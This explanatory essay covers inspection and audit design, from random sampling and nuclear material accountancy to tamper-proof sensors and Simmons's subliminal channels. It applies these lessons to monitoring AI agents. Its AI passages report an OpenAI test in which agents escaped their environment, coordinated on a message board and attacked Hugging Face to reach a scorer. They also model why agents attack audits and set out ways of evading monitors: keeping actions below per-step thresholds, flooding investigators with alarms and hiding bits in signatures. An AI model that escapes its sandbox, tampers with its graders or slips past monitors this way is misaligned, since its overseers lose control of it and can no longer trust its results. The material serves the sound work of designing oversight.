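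With a 5% chance of detection, exaggerating has an expected cost of 0.2 + (0.05 × 2) = 0.3, so the applicant exaggerates. At 40%, the expected cost rises to 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead. The two options cost the same at a detection rate of 20%. Audits can therefore make a question worth asking even when the answer is so easy to fake that a lender without audits might have to ignore it.

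Ebrahimi and Franceschetti allow for audits that wrongly accuse honest applicants, and find that total welfare is highest at the lowest audit intensity that deters cheating. Applicants respond only to the chance of detection multiplied by the stakes, so rare audits with severe penalties deter as well as frequent audits with mild ones. A firm that isn't harmed by its own false accusations will prefer severe penalties because it can then run fewer audits. Society does better with more audits and milder penalties, because each false accusation then does less damage.

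### Checking a random sample

Inspectors often have to choose which items to check as well as when to visit. Suppose a warehouse holds 1,000 sealed containers and its operator has falsified the records of ten. An inspector opens some containers at random and can recognise any false record.

If the inspector checks n of the 1,000 containers, they miss each false one with probability 1 − n/1,000, and miss all ten with probability of roughly (1 − n/1,000) to the tenth power. Setting that equal to 5% gives n = 259. The exact calculation, which accounts for the inspector never opening the same container twice, gives 258. Checking about a quarter of the warehouse is enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one false record.

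Random sampling works well against a large fraud but poorly against a violation that needs only one container, because the number of checks required depends heavily on how many records the operator has falsified. With 100 false records, about 30 checks would be enough, but with only one, the inspector would have to open 950 containers.

All of this assumes that the operator does not know the sample. If it learns in advance which 258 containers the inspector will open, it can put all ten false records among the other 742, and the inspector will find none. If it learns only half of the sample, the chance of detection falls from 95% to about 80%.

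The order of events matters as much as secrecy. The operator should have to declare its records before anyone draws the sample, and the inspector should reach the chosen containers before the operator can correct them. Otherwise the operator could wait for the draw and then fix only the records the inspector was about to see.

An AI developer has an advantage here, because it can record everything its agents do and choose what to review afterwards. If it draws the sample after an agent has finished working, the agent cannot find out in advance which tasks will be reviewed. Suppose a developer has records of 100,000 tasks and 63 contain a serious violation, close to the rate at which OpenAI's monitor flagged Astra's simulated coding work. A random sample of about 4,600 tasks would have a 95% chance of including at least one violation. If reviewers overlook 30% of the violations they see, the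 developer would need to sample about 6,600 tasks for the same chance of catching one. Reviewing records afterwards can reveal that a model misbehaves, but it cannot stop the first harmful action.

### False reports over twelve rounds

Companies that report regularly to a regulator have many chances to adapt to its audits. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates this relationship, drawing on European rules for large online platforms. A firm reports a figure between 0 and 1 in each of twelve rounds, which represent six years of half-yearly reports. In the rounds it audits, the regulator compares the report with the true figure and raises an alarm if the gap is too large to be due to chance.

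Burnat and Davidson tested five ways to misreport. The table gives the results when the regulator audits every third round. A value of 12 means the regulator never catches the firm.

| Tactic | What the firm reports | Average rounds before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The figure from two rounds earlier | 6.4 |
| Drift | The true figure plus 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Cherry-picking | The highest of five estimates | 2.7 |
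| Attrition | The true figure plus 0.05, based on far fewer cases, whenever the truth is below 0.40 | 12 |
| Off-audit drift | The truth in audited rounds, and the true figure plus 0.05 in the rest | 12 |

The two tactics that always succeed show the two ways a false report can go undetected. In off-audit drift, the firm misreports only when nobody is checking. In attrition, it also misreports during audits, but supplies evidence too weak for the regulator to tell the falsehood from noise. When the true figure is near 0.5, a report based on 1,000 cases triggers an alarm if it is off by more than about 0.031. With only 100 cases, that threshold rises to 0.098, so a misstatement of 0.05 triggers no alarm.

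More frequent audits would leave fewer rounds for off-audit drift but would not help with attrition. Requiring at least 500 cases per report exposed attrition at the first audit, but would also flag an honest firm with few cases. Burnat and Davidson also tried auditing every round after the first suspicious gap. The firm that lied only between scheduled audits never triggered this, because its audited reports were all true.

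Keeping the schedule private defeated off-audit drift. When the regulator drew four of the twelve rounds at random and published them, it never caught the firm. When it published only the method and kept the draw private, the firm had to try other strategies. A firm that always exaggerated lasted an average of 1.3 rounds, and one that guessed four audit rounds and told the truth in those lasted 2.1. The regulator caught both in all 30 runs. This is unsurprising, since the guesser escapes only if all four guesses are right, a chance of one in 495.

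A firm that exaggerated less often would be more likely to escape detection. It would escape two times in three if it exaggerated in just one round, and about 42% of the time if it did so in two. Whether it would take that risk depends on the penalty, which the simulation doesn't include. Burnat and Davidson also chose the firm's tactics themselves and gave the regulator perfect knowledge of the truth in audited rounds. Their results are good evidence about how particular tactics and schedules interact, but not about how often real firms cheat.

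### Predictable visits to fish markets

A field experiment in Chile examined how vendors respond when they can learn an inspection schedule. Each September, Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, an endangered fish, while it reproduces. Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018), in *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, worked with the national fisheries agency to vary inspections across outdoor markets in central Chile. Inspectors visited some markets on a predictable schedule and others at unpredictable times, and they visited some more often than others. To measure illegal sales independently of the inspectors, the researchers sent people posing as shoppers to try to buy hake.

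The visits reduced sales overall, but vendors adapted. Some took the hake off display and sold it from a hidden supply. Others kept it on ice and said it was caught in August, when fishing was still legal. Predictable visits did little to reduce the true availability of hake, while unpredictable ones reduced it substantially.

More frequent inspections of the markets backfired. Vendors learned from each visit what inspectors looked at and which excuses they accepted, so with more visits they got better at hiding fish sooner. The simplest inspection game does not easily explain this, because it assumes that every visit catches any violation and more visits can only help. Keeping the next date secret does not fix a weak method of inspection, so an inspector may have to vary what it checks as well as when it comes.

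A campaign that asked consumers not to buy hake in September achieved about two-thirds of the gains of random inspections, and it was cheaper and easier to run. Inspectors of weapons or AI agents can rarely ask customers for help in this way.

### What to publish and what to withhold

An inspector can usually publish the rules, the list of sites or records it may check, the rate of inspection and the penalties. Publishing them helps deter violations, since a party that doesn't know the rate may underestimate it and break the rules. It also lets honest parties see what the rules require.

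The inspector should keep each random draw secret until the monitored party can no longer change its behaviour in response. After a visit, the inspector can publish the draw so that the monitored party can check whether it is being inspected at the announced rate or singled out. Publishing draws is safe if each one is independent of earlier ones, but if the inspector has a fixed number of visits, the monitored party can work out from past draws how many remain.

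A plan of this kind still works if it is disclosed, as long as the draw is random. A party may work out a schedule that an official tries to randomize by hand, so the draw should come from a real source of randomness.

### When the audit is within reach

In the inspection game, the monitored party can either comply or violate. A party that can alter the evidence has a third option, which is to violate and erase the evidence. In the earlier example, a violation is worth 10, the penalty is 50 and the inspection rate is 21%. If erasing the evidence costs 4, the party gains 6 by violating and erasing it. Raising the penalty to 500 doesn't change this, because the party never expects to pay it, so a penalty can deter only violations that are worth less than the cost of tampering.

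In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability, AI agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, and 684 of them joined the attack.

By then the agents could already produce correct answers to their tasks by an illegitimate shortcut. But according to the published description of the test, a scorer would check how each answer was obtained, and the agents believed it would reject theirs. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 were looking for the scorer's code, information about the scorer, or access to it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

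Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, models the decision to attack as a mean-field game, in which many similar players respond to what the crowd does as a whole. If the check exists, an agent with an illegitimate answer can pass only by changing the record or the scorer's judgement. If the check does not exist, the agent would have passed anyway, and by attacking it risks detection for nothing. Attacking can therefore pay only when

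belief in the check × reach > (1 − belief in the check) × risk of detection.

"Reach" measures how easily the agents, alone or together, can alter the record, and "risk" is the risk they perceive in attacking. Rearranging shows that no agent attacks if its belief is at or below a threshold of risk/(risk + reach). If risk and reach are both 1, the threshold is 50%. Cutting reach to 0.25 raises it to 80%, and so does increasing risk to 4. If the agents can't alter the record at all, any agent that sees some risk in attacking won't attack at any belief short of certainty.

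Graber concludes that a more credible audit gives agents more reason to attack it. In inspector leadership, by contrast, a credible threat of inspection makes the party comply. These agents were different because they believed they could no longer comply. They thought the shortcut had permanently tainted their records, and many had tasks that no model had ever solved honestly. An announced audit deters a party that still has a practical way to follow the rules, but it may push one that has already broken them to tamper with the evidence.

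One response is to announce that nobody will check, which would remove the motive for this kind of attack but make the test worthless. Another is to make agents expect detection, for example by planting targets that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. Graber prefers to put the record out of reach, because that works without knowing what the agents believe. Graber also admits that this result is nearly true by definition, since agents in the model have no other reason to attack.

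The model's logic is stronger than its fit to the incident. In the best-supported version, agents do not influence each other. They hold different beliefs about the scorer and respond to a series of public discoveries. Graber took the times of these discoveries from the record instead of predicting them. This version reproduces five of six features of the attack, but nobody has measured the agents' beliefs directly, and the model leaves out the small group of coordinators that made the discoveries the other agents used. OpenAI's monitoring raised no alert until about a week after activity on the board had died down, so the incident also provides little evidence about how agents respond to a real chance of detection.

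Hiding the scoring rule would probably not have solved the problem. Most of the agents that joined in the busiest hour wanted to learn more about the scorer, so greater secrecy might have given them more reason to break in. A random draw carries the same risk if the inspector stores it where the monitored party can reach it. Making the draw at the last moment, or after the agent has finished, is safer because the agent can't find the result in advance.

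## Setting the alarm threshold when data can be falsified

An inspector with good timing and a good instrument still has to decide how large a discrepancy justifies an alarm. A party that knows the threshold can keep its violations below it, or weaken the evidence so that they don't trigger the alarm, as the firm with the shrinking samples did. Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem since the 1970s, because some plants handle plutonium as a liquid or powder, which inspectors cannot count item by item.

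### What should be there and what is

Material accountancy treats a plant rather like a bank account. The operator takes the opening stock, adds what arrived and subtracts what left, which gives the amount that should be there. It then measures what is there. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + arrivals − departures) − measured closing stock

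The answer should be zero for a store of sealed items, but a plant that processes liquids and powders almost never gets zero, because every measurement contains some error.

Inspectors most want to detect a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. For plutonium, this is 8 kg.

The IAEA expects a measurement error of about 1% at plants that separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, compared with 0.2% at uranium enrichment plants and 25% in waste stores. For a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, 1% is 80 kg. This is the standard deviation of the annual balance, so if the operator is honest, the balance would fall within 80 kg of zero in about two years out of three.

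To keep false alarms to 5%, the inspector has to set the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above zero. The standard deviation is 80 kg, so the threshold is 132 kg. For the alarm to sound 95% of the time, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, or 263 kg. That is about 33 significant quantities of 8 kg each. If the state took only 8 kg, the alarm would sound 6% of the time, compared with 5% if it took nothing.

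The figures for real plants are similar. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, cites a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT that put the detectable loss at Japan's Rokkasho plant at 246 kg a year. Lyman argues that nuclear inspectors could accept more false alarms in order to catch more diversions, as people have at airports since the attacks of September 2001.

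In the 8-tonne plant this would achieve little. Allowing false alarms in 20% of years would lower the threshold to 67 kg, but the inspector would still catch an 8 kg loss only 23% of the time. The plant would have to cut its measurement error from 1% to 0.03% for the inspector to catch that loss 95% of the time with false alarms in 5% of years.

### Spreading a loss over many balances

Another remedy is to calculate the balance more often, so that less plutonium passes through between measurements. In *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (1985), Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg studied a model plant that takes in about 250 kg of plutonium every five working days. The standard deviation of one five-day balance is only 4 kg, so a sudden loss of 13 kg would trigger an alarm 95% of the time.

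A state that knows this can take the plutonium slowly. If it takes 50 kg over 60 periods, or about 18 months, each balance is short by only 0.8 kg, far less than its error. Adding up the balances is of limited help. In the model plant, the total has a standard deviation of 154 kg. It would be about 31 kg if the errors were independent, but a scale that reads slightly high today will probably do so next week too, and such errors accumulate.

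If the pattern of losses is known, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, gives the test most likely to detect them, which uses a weighted sum of the balances. But the inspector doesn't know the pattern, and the diverter may choose it knowing the test. Avenhaus and colleagues therefore looked for the test with the highest chance of detection when the diverter chooses the pattern that best evades it. They found that this test uses only the total of the balances.

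The total of the balances depends only on how much is missing, so the diverter gains nothing by rearranging its thefts. No other test does better than the total if the diverter makes its losses proportional to Se, where S is the covariance matrix of the balance errors and e is a column of ones. The Neyman-Pearson lemma weights the balances by S⁻¹ times the losses, which is proportional to e, so every balance counts equally and the best test is the plain total. In a plant whose errors stay much the same from period to period, this pattern is close to an equal loss in every period.

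The inspector can therefore publish this test without weakening it. However, its guaranteed chance of detection in the model plant is only 9% for a loss of 50 kg and reaches 94% for 500 kg.

It is also slow, giving a result only after 18 months. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium oxide into bomb components in one to three weeks. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, show that the inspector loses nothing by waiting for the last balance if neither side cares when the alarm comes. If timing matters, they recommend judging a test by its average time to an alarm, both when the party violates and when it complies.

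Faster tests first correct each balance by subtracting what the earlier balances would predict. This removes most of a constant instrument error and makes a sudden loss stand out. But a steady theft that began on the first day looks the same as a constant instrument error, so the correction removes most of that too. The table shows how often Avenhaus and colleagues detected losses with running sums of uncorrected and corrected balances. Each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole 18 months.

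| Loss over 60 periods | Uncorrected balances | Corrected balances |
|---|---|---|
| 50 kg, taken in two blocks of six periods | 9% | over 99% |
| 50 kg, spread evenly | 9% | 5% |
| 500 kg, spread evenly | 94% | 26% |

When the loss came in blocks, tests on the corrected balances raised the alarm within about five periods on average. Avenhaus and colleagues recommend using one test of each kind and dividing the permitted false alarms between them. This reduces detection only modestly, since a test on the total with a 2.5% false alarm rate would still catch an even loss of 500 kg 90% of the time. They advise against running every available test because that would cause too many false alarms.

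Neither kind of test reliably catches someone who slowly takes 50 kg, enough for six bombs. *Material Balance Areas and Frequencies For Large Reprocessing Plants* also finds that slow diversion is hard to detect even with frequent balances over small areas. Inspectors therefore use seals and cameras as well as accountancy.

### When the operator falsifies its reports

These calculations assume that the operator's measurements are inaccurate but honest, but an operator can also falsify them. *Material Accountability and Its Verification* (Avenhaus and Nakicenovic, 1975) describes how an operator might dilute its samples of incoming material so that the plant appears to have received less plutonium than it did. The operator could then remove the difference, and the books would still balance. The IAEA warns that an operator can also use unverified entries, such as plutonium discarded with waste,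 to adjust the balance to a desired value.

To catch this, the inspector remeasures a random sample of items and compares the results with the operator's. The inspector scales up the differences to estimate how much the operator has overstated or understated in total, and raises an alarm if either this estimate or the material balance is too far from zero.

An operator that knows both thresholds can lower its chance of being caught by hiding part of its theft in measurement error and part by falsifying data. Suppose it wants to steal 10 kg, the errors in the two figures are independent and each have a standard deviation of 4 kg, and each test has a 2.5% false alarm rate. If the operator relies entirely on measurement error to hide the loss, the inspector catches it 71% of the time. If it hides half the loss each way, the chance falls to 42%.

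Testing the sum of the two figures, with a 5% false alarm rate, would give a 55% chance of detecting the theft however the operator divided it. *Verification of the near real time accountancy data* similarly finds that the best test combines the two figures, weighted according to their variances. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic prefer separate tests because these show where a problem lies. An inspector could use the combined test to decide whether to raise an alarm and the separate figures to investigate it.

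The inspector must also decide how many items to remeasure. The IAEA uses the formula n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of items, β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and D is the smallest number of items the operator would have to falsify. In a hypothetical store with 400 cans of 2 kg each, the operator wants to divert 8 kg and the inspector wants a 90% chance of detecting it.

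| Plutonium taken from each affected can | Cans affected | Cans to check | Measurement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg (all of it) | 4 | 176 | Quick check that plutonium is present |
| 200 g (10%) | 40 | 23 | Fairly accurate measurement |
| 20 g (1%) | 400 | 3 | Precise laboratory analysis |

If the operator takes a little from every can, any sample will include a falsified can, but a crude instrument won't detect the loss. If the operator instead empties a few cans, each loss is obvious, but the sample is less likely to include one of those cans. The inspector can cover both strategies and everything in between by combining many quick checks with a few precise ones. This works even if the operator knows the sampling plan, as long as they don't know which cans will be drawn. It also assumes that the operator can't forge the readings, a problem the next section addresses.

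### Why most alarms are false

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Say that ten of 10,000 annual balances conceal a diversion large enough for the test to catch 95% of the time. With a 5% false alarm rate, inspectors would get about 500 false alarms and nine or ten real ones, so only 2% of alarms would be real. The IAEA generally chooses a lower false alarm rate, such as 1%, to limit the number of discrepancies it has to investigate. In this example, that would leave about 100 false alarms and eight real ones.

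A party can exploit this by provoking harmless alarms, for example by keeping careless but legal records. If the inspectors can properly investigate 110 alarms a year, they can investigate all 108. If the party adds 300 harmless ones and the inspectors choose which to investigate at random, the chance that they both flag and investigate a given diversion falls from 83% to 22%. The party may also learn where the threshold lies and which explanations the inspectors accept, much as the Chilean fish vendors did.

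Raising the threshold would reward a plant that causes false alarms on purpose. Inspectors can instead treat the number of alarms as evidence. A plant that draws up 12 balances a year, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, would have three or more false alarms in about one year in 5,000. Three alarms in a year therefore suggest that the plant's instruments are faulty or that someone is causing the alarms, and either would justify more inspections at the plant's expense. Inspectors should also keep investigating a random share of the kinds of alarm that usually prove harmless, since a violator would want its own alarm to look like one.

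### What happens after an alarm

*After Detection—What?* (1961), by the American strategist Fred Iklé, argues that detection deters a violator only if the violator expects to lose more from other governments' response than it gains from the violation. An ambiguous alarm makes a response less likely, because governments that would rather not act can accept an innocent explanation.

Avenhaus and Nakicenovic treat an alarm as the start of a "second action level", in which inspectors find out whether anyone has diverted material. In 1985, Avenhaus and colleagues noted that inspectors still had no generally accepted procedure for this stage.

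A plutonium fuel plant at Tokai in Japan shows how long it can take to resolve a discrepancy. According to Lyman, plutonium powder stuck to the equipment after the plant opened in 1988, and by 1994 the amount unaccounted for had reached about 69 kg. The operator could measure the powder without removing it, but the uncertainty was about 15%, too large to rule out a diversion of 8 kg. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the sealed boxes in which it handled plutonium, and the operator refused. It agreed to shut down and clean the plant only after an outside group made the discrepancy public. The work cost $100 million, and in November 1996 the operator announced that less than 10 kg remained unaccounted for.

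Accountancy did find a real loss at the Thorp plant in Britain, where a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The accounting staff noticed a discrepancy in March 2005, before any safety instrument gave a clear warning, but the leak had begun eight months earlier and took another month to confirm. Someone secretly removing plutonium would have tried to make the discrepancy harder to see.

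The threshold should also depend on how well inspectors can investigate alarms. Avenhaus and Okada apply inspector leadership to this choice and conclude that inspectors should announce a threshold just low enough that the party does no better by violating than by complying.

Suppose that a state gains 10 from a successful theft of 8 kg from the 8-tonne plant, loses 50 if it is caught, and loses 5 from a false alarm if it is honest. The threshold is then about 81 kg. An honest plant would set off an alarm in about 15% of years, and the inspector would catch a theft about 18% of the time. That is just enough to deter theft, because the loss from being caught is five times the gain from a successful theft.

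This works only if the investigation can tell an honest plant from a dishonest one. If it can't, the state also loses 50 from a false alarm, so honesty gives it little protection. To deter the theft, the threshold would have to be so low that an honest plant set off an alarm in more than 90% of years, which no state would accept. The two sides should therefore agree, before any alarm, on how soon the operator must repeat its measurements, when it must open its equipment, and what happens if it refuses.

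### Small steps by an AI agent

An AI monitor that judges each action separately has the same weakness as an inspector who looks only at five-day balances. Suppose a monitor gives every action a suspicion score and raises an alarm at 3. An honest agent's scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A dishonest agent's actions look only slightly worse, with an average score of 0.3.

Over 100 actions, the monitor would raise at least one alarm for 13% of honest agents and 29% of dishonest ones. If it instead added up the 100 scores, with the threshold set to keep false alarms at 13%, it would catch 97% of the dishonest agents. The scores are the same in both cases, but adding them up helps because the small differences between honest and dishonest agents' scores accumulate faster than the random errors do.

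The total is also more sensitive to consistent mistakes, as in a plutonium plant. If the monitor scores a legitimate kind of work, such as security testing, 0.1 too high at every step, the false alarm rate for that work rises from 13% to 44%. A developer can reduce this problem by calibrating the monitor on work that people have carefully checked, as a plant checks its scales with known weights.

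A monitor can limit some totals directly, without a suspicion score. If an agent may read up to 1,000 customer records per request, it could make 50 requests for 900 records each and collect 45,000 without breaking the limit. The monitor should therefore also limit the total number of records read, counting across conversations and across copies of the agent that work together.

A running total may still cross the alarm threshold too late to prevent serious harm. An irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of a database, needs its own check beforehand, however good the agent's record is.

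Developers have more room to set a low threshold than nuclear inspectors do, because pausing an agent is far less disruptive than shutting down a plant. But they also have many more cases to judge. If 63 of 100,000 tasks contain a serious violation and the monitor catches 95% of them with a 1% false alarm rate, it flags about 60 violations and 1,000 honest tasks. Developers may be able to pause all of these tasks automatically, but someone still has to find the 60 violations among them.

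## Securing sensors and data in the monitored party's hands

An alarm threshold is useful only if the readings behind it are genuine. After inspectors install a camera or a seismometer in another country and leave, the host has unsupervised access to the instrument for months. The host also usually controls the power supply and the network that carries the data out.

According to Tolk's *Authentication in Arms Control* (2015), inspectors need to establish that the data come from the right equipment, date from the agreed period and have reached them unaltered. They also need to establish that the equipment accurately reports conditions at the site.

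### Attacks and defences

A host can attack the data, the instrument or the scene in front of the instrument.

| Attack | Example | Main defence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forging | Sending invented readings | A digital signature made inside the instrument | Theft or replacement of the key |
| Altering | Changing a real reading on its way out | The same signature, which no longer matches | Theft or replacement of the key |
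| Replaying | Sending last week's quiet recording again | A counter and time stamp in each signed message | Short delays |
| Blocking | Cutting the cable | Regular "all OK" messages, with silence treated as an alarm | Innocent power failures |
| Opening the instrument | Copying its key or rewiring its sensor | Seals and enclosures that reveal tampering or erase the key | An expert who leaves no trace |
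| Feeding a false scene | Holding a photograph in front of a camera | Overlapping sensors, surprise tests and visits | A fake good enough to pass them all |

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The instrument combines each reading with a private key to produce a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that reading. If even one digit of the reading is changed, the check fails. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

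A signature alone does not stop a host from recording an hour of quiet sensor data and resending it during a bomb test, because the old signature is still valid. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes monitoring devices from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, that include a rising counter in every signed message. If a number repeats, someone has replayed a message, and if a number is skipped, a message is missing.

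Inspectors also have to decide how to interpret missing messages, since storms and power failures can stop messages just as tampering can. An instrument with a battery and internal memory can send the missing data later. If the power fails suspiciously often, the inspectors can ask for more visits.

Some deployed sensors lack these protections. Route Fifty's *Sensors That Track Earthquakes Are Hackable, Researchers Find* (2021) reports that a Greek team could interrupt and falsify data from networked seismic sensors. The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban sends its data over encrypted connections, but academic stations may not. An encrypted connection protects data only in transit, so Draelos, in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended authenticating data at all critical stations. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide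 Stations* (1999) showed that stations that detect radioactive particles could sign their data and check that commands were genuine. Without that check, a host might send an instrument a forged command to change its settings.

No signature protects against a false scene. If the host holds a photograph of a full storeroom in front of a camera, the camera will sign a genuine picture of the photograph.

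One defence is to make the instrument hard to separate from its surroundings. Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* describes seismic sensors that engineers would seal in a steel tube, lower into a drilled hole and cover with concrete. The seismometers themselves would probably detect anyone trying to dig them out.

Inspectors can also test the instrument with events the host can't predict. A large earthquake reaches many stations, so a seismometer playing back an old recording would miss an earthquake that nearby stations recorded. In a storeroom, inspectors could install a lamp that flashes at random moments and check that the camera records each flash.

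### Seals and keys

A seal shows whether someone has opened a container. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption* (Coram, Hymel and colleagues) describes a battery-powered Sandia seal with a loop of optical fibre. Opening the container breaks the loop, and the seal sends a message to the inspectors. If the seal detects an attempt to get inside its own case, it destroys its keys and switches to a default key, which warns the inspectors not to trust it.

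The inspectors also need to know which key belongs to which device. In Sandia's first version, the device and the inspectors shared a secret signing key, which staff loaded by hand. Anyone who stole a copy could forge signatures.

The next version generated its own key pair and kept the private key inside the case. But it sent the public key over the facility's network, where the operator could substitute a public key of its own. An operator that had also stolen the separate encryption key could then alter each message and sign it again, and the inspectors would accept the forgeries because they would be checking them against the operator's key.

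Sandia addressed this by preparing the device in a secure place, such as the inspectors' headquarters. The inspectors' machine signs the device's public key there, before the operator has access to the device. The operator can't forge that signature, so a substituted key fails the signature check.

The older design still has some advantages, as it uses less power and its simpler electronics are easier for a suspicious party to search for hidden functions.

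Signatures are robust to disclosure of their design, but seals and enclosures are less so. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, found little public information about how the best commercial enclosures resist tampering, probably because their makers rely partly on secrecy. They add that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken. Inspectors should therefore assume that a patient expert can defeat any one seal, and combine seals with cameras and random visits.

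### Two fears about one seismometer

In the early 1970s, Sandia was designing seismic stations for Soviet territory to check compliance with a proposed ban on all nuclear tests. The United States, as the monitor, feared that the Soviet Union would forge the data, while the Soviet Union, as the host, feared that the stations would secretly send out other information. Encrypting everything would have made the data hard to forge, but it would also have kept the host from reading what was leaving its territory.

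The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons worked on this problem at Sandia for nearly two decades. In *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, he writes that it was apparently the first case that required authentication without secrecy.

The ciphers available in 1972 used the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so a host that could check a message could also forge one. Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise. The station would send its readings unencrypted, followed by a short code calculated from the readings and a secret key. After the station sent the message, the United States would give the Soviet Union the key.

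The Soviet Union could then repeat the calculation and confirm that the code contained nothing else. To hide a message in the code, the United States would have needed to find a key that turned those readings into the code it wanted, which was as hard as the problem a Soviet forger would face. Using a new key for each short block of data reduced the wait to about the delay of a two-way satellite link, but the host still had to trust the monitor during that time.

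Public-key cryptography, which researchers first described publicly a few years later, removed the wait. The United States could put a private key in the borehole, inside a package that would erase the key if anyone tampered with the package, and give the Soviet Union the public key. Soviet officials could hold each message briefly to read it before releasing it, but they could not forge one that the Americans would accept.

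This protected both sides from the dangers they had originally feared, but the United States still knew the private key, so it could forge messages. If it took evidence of a Soviet test to the United Nations, the Soviet Union could say that the Americans had forged it, and the Americans could not prove otherwise.

One option was for the station to generate its own key after both sides had sealed it. Neither government would then know the key, but each might suspect the other of building hidden functions into the equipment. Anderson describes a remedy called cut and choose, in which one side builds several devices and the other takes some of them apart. If the inspecting side picks nine out of ten to dismantle and installs the last, a single doctored device has a 10% chance of being installed, and if two are doctored, at least one will be dismantled. The method works only if the inspectors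 can recognise hidden functions when they take the devices apart.

### A chain of three private keys

Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, presented a solution in which each party has to trust only the equipment it contributed. With a host, a monitor and one outside arbiter, such as an international organisation, it works like this:

1. Each of the three builds its own encryption unit, with a private key that nobody else knows, and gives the others the matching public key.
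2. The station takes a reading and adds its station number, the date, the time and a message number.
3. One party's unit encrypts this message with its private key. The next party's unit encrypts the result, and the last party's unit encrypts it again.
4. The host undoes the three layers with the public keys and checks that the message contains only what the treaty allows.
5. The monitor and the arbiter undo the layers in the same way. They accept the message if the expected station number, date and other details appear.

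Every party can read all the data at any time, but forging a message that passes every check requires all three private keys. The monitor can't invent evidence because it lacks the keys of the host and the arbiter. If the host and the arbiter conspire against the monitor, it will recognise their forgeries because they lack its key.

The host can't disown an incriminating message by publishing its key and claiming anyone could have written it, because the other two keys would still be secret. At worst, if all the other parties conspired, the monitor would still know which messages were genuine but could not convince outsiders.

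Sandia had also considered merging the parties' keys into one key that none of them would know. The logic was sound, but the parties would have had to trust the equipment that used the merged key. Separate units avoid this problem but make the system less reliable. If each of three units works 99% of the time and they fail independently, the whole chain works about 97% of the time.

Simmons assumed that the sensor was sound and that cheating could occur only in the handling of its data. The chain of signatures therefore doesn't protect against someone showing the sensor a false scene, because the resulting data would pass authentication with three signatures just as it would with one.

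### The missiles in 1,000 silos

A message that passes all these checks can still carry hidden information. In *The history of subliminal channels* (1998), Simmons recounts discovering this while examining a 1978 American plan. The plan would have let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them.

In Anderson's version of the story, trucks would move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy every silo. A Soviet sensor in each silo would detect whether a missile was there, sign a one-bit answer and send it to Moscow through an American facility. Ten more bits would be enough to identify the silo, since ten bits have 1,024 possible combinations.

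Simmons realised that the signature could carry those bits. In a toy version, each signed answer is a two-digit number, and the Soviet Union has given the Americans a machine to decode it. The Americans receive 62, decode it as "full" and pass it on. They don't know that 17 also decodes as "full", or that the sensor's designers programmed it to send 17 from the northern half of the field and 62 from the southern half. Moscow learns that the silo is full and in the southern half, although the Americans have read the whole message and found nothing wrong.

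A sensor with access to its own position could reveal it gradually. If each answer carried two hidden bits, five answers would be enough to locate the silo. Moscow would then learn from each later answer whether that silo was full.

Simmons called such a hidden path a subliminal channel and illustrated it with a story about two prisoners in separate cells. The warden lets them exchange messages as long as he can read everything, because he hopes to fool one of them with a forged message. The prisoners expect this, so they insist on a way to authenticate their messages, and they use it to hide their escape plan.

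In the simplest kind of subliminal channel, hiding information makes forgery easier. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives the example of a 48-bit message followed by 16 zeros, all encrypted together. A forger who sends a random number has one chance in 65,536 that it will decode to something ending in 16 zeros. If the designers create 1,024 valid encodings of each message, they can hide ten bits, but the forger's chance rises to one in 64. Some later signature schemes had spare room for hidden bits, so using it did not make forgery easier. By 1998, popular schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits, compared with a couple in the first examples.

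The United States never used the missile-counting plan. Parts of Simmons's account of the treaty background are disputed, including whether the SALT II treaty called for any reduction in Minuteman missiles. He may have confused the Minuteman with the newer MX missile, but the mathematics of the hidden channel is the same either way.

### Removing the choice

Any free choice left in a message can carry another message. A designer might use the random number in a signature, the last digit of a measurement, the order of the records or the exact second of transmission.

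The safest defence against a device hiding data in its signatures is to give it no choice of signature. Anderson recommends a fully deterministic signature method, such as the basic form of RSA, a widely used public-key system. It allows only one valid signature for each message, so any other signature fails the public check. Other methods use a new random number each time, and a device can try one number after another until the signature contains the bits to be sent. For ten hidden bits, this takes about 1,000 attempts on average, which is little work for a computer.

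Sandia's newer monitoring devices use a signature method of this second type, according to Brotz. A host worried about hidden messages would need some other assurance about how the devices choose their random numbers.

Simmons's chain does not remove the problem either. If the monitor's unit can encode the same message in two ways, anyone can use the public keys to strip off the other layers and see which one the unit used. The host should therefore insist that every unit in the chain be deterministic.

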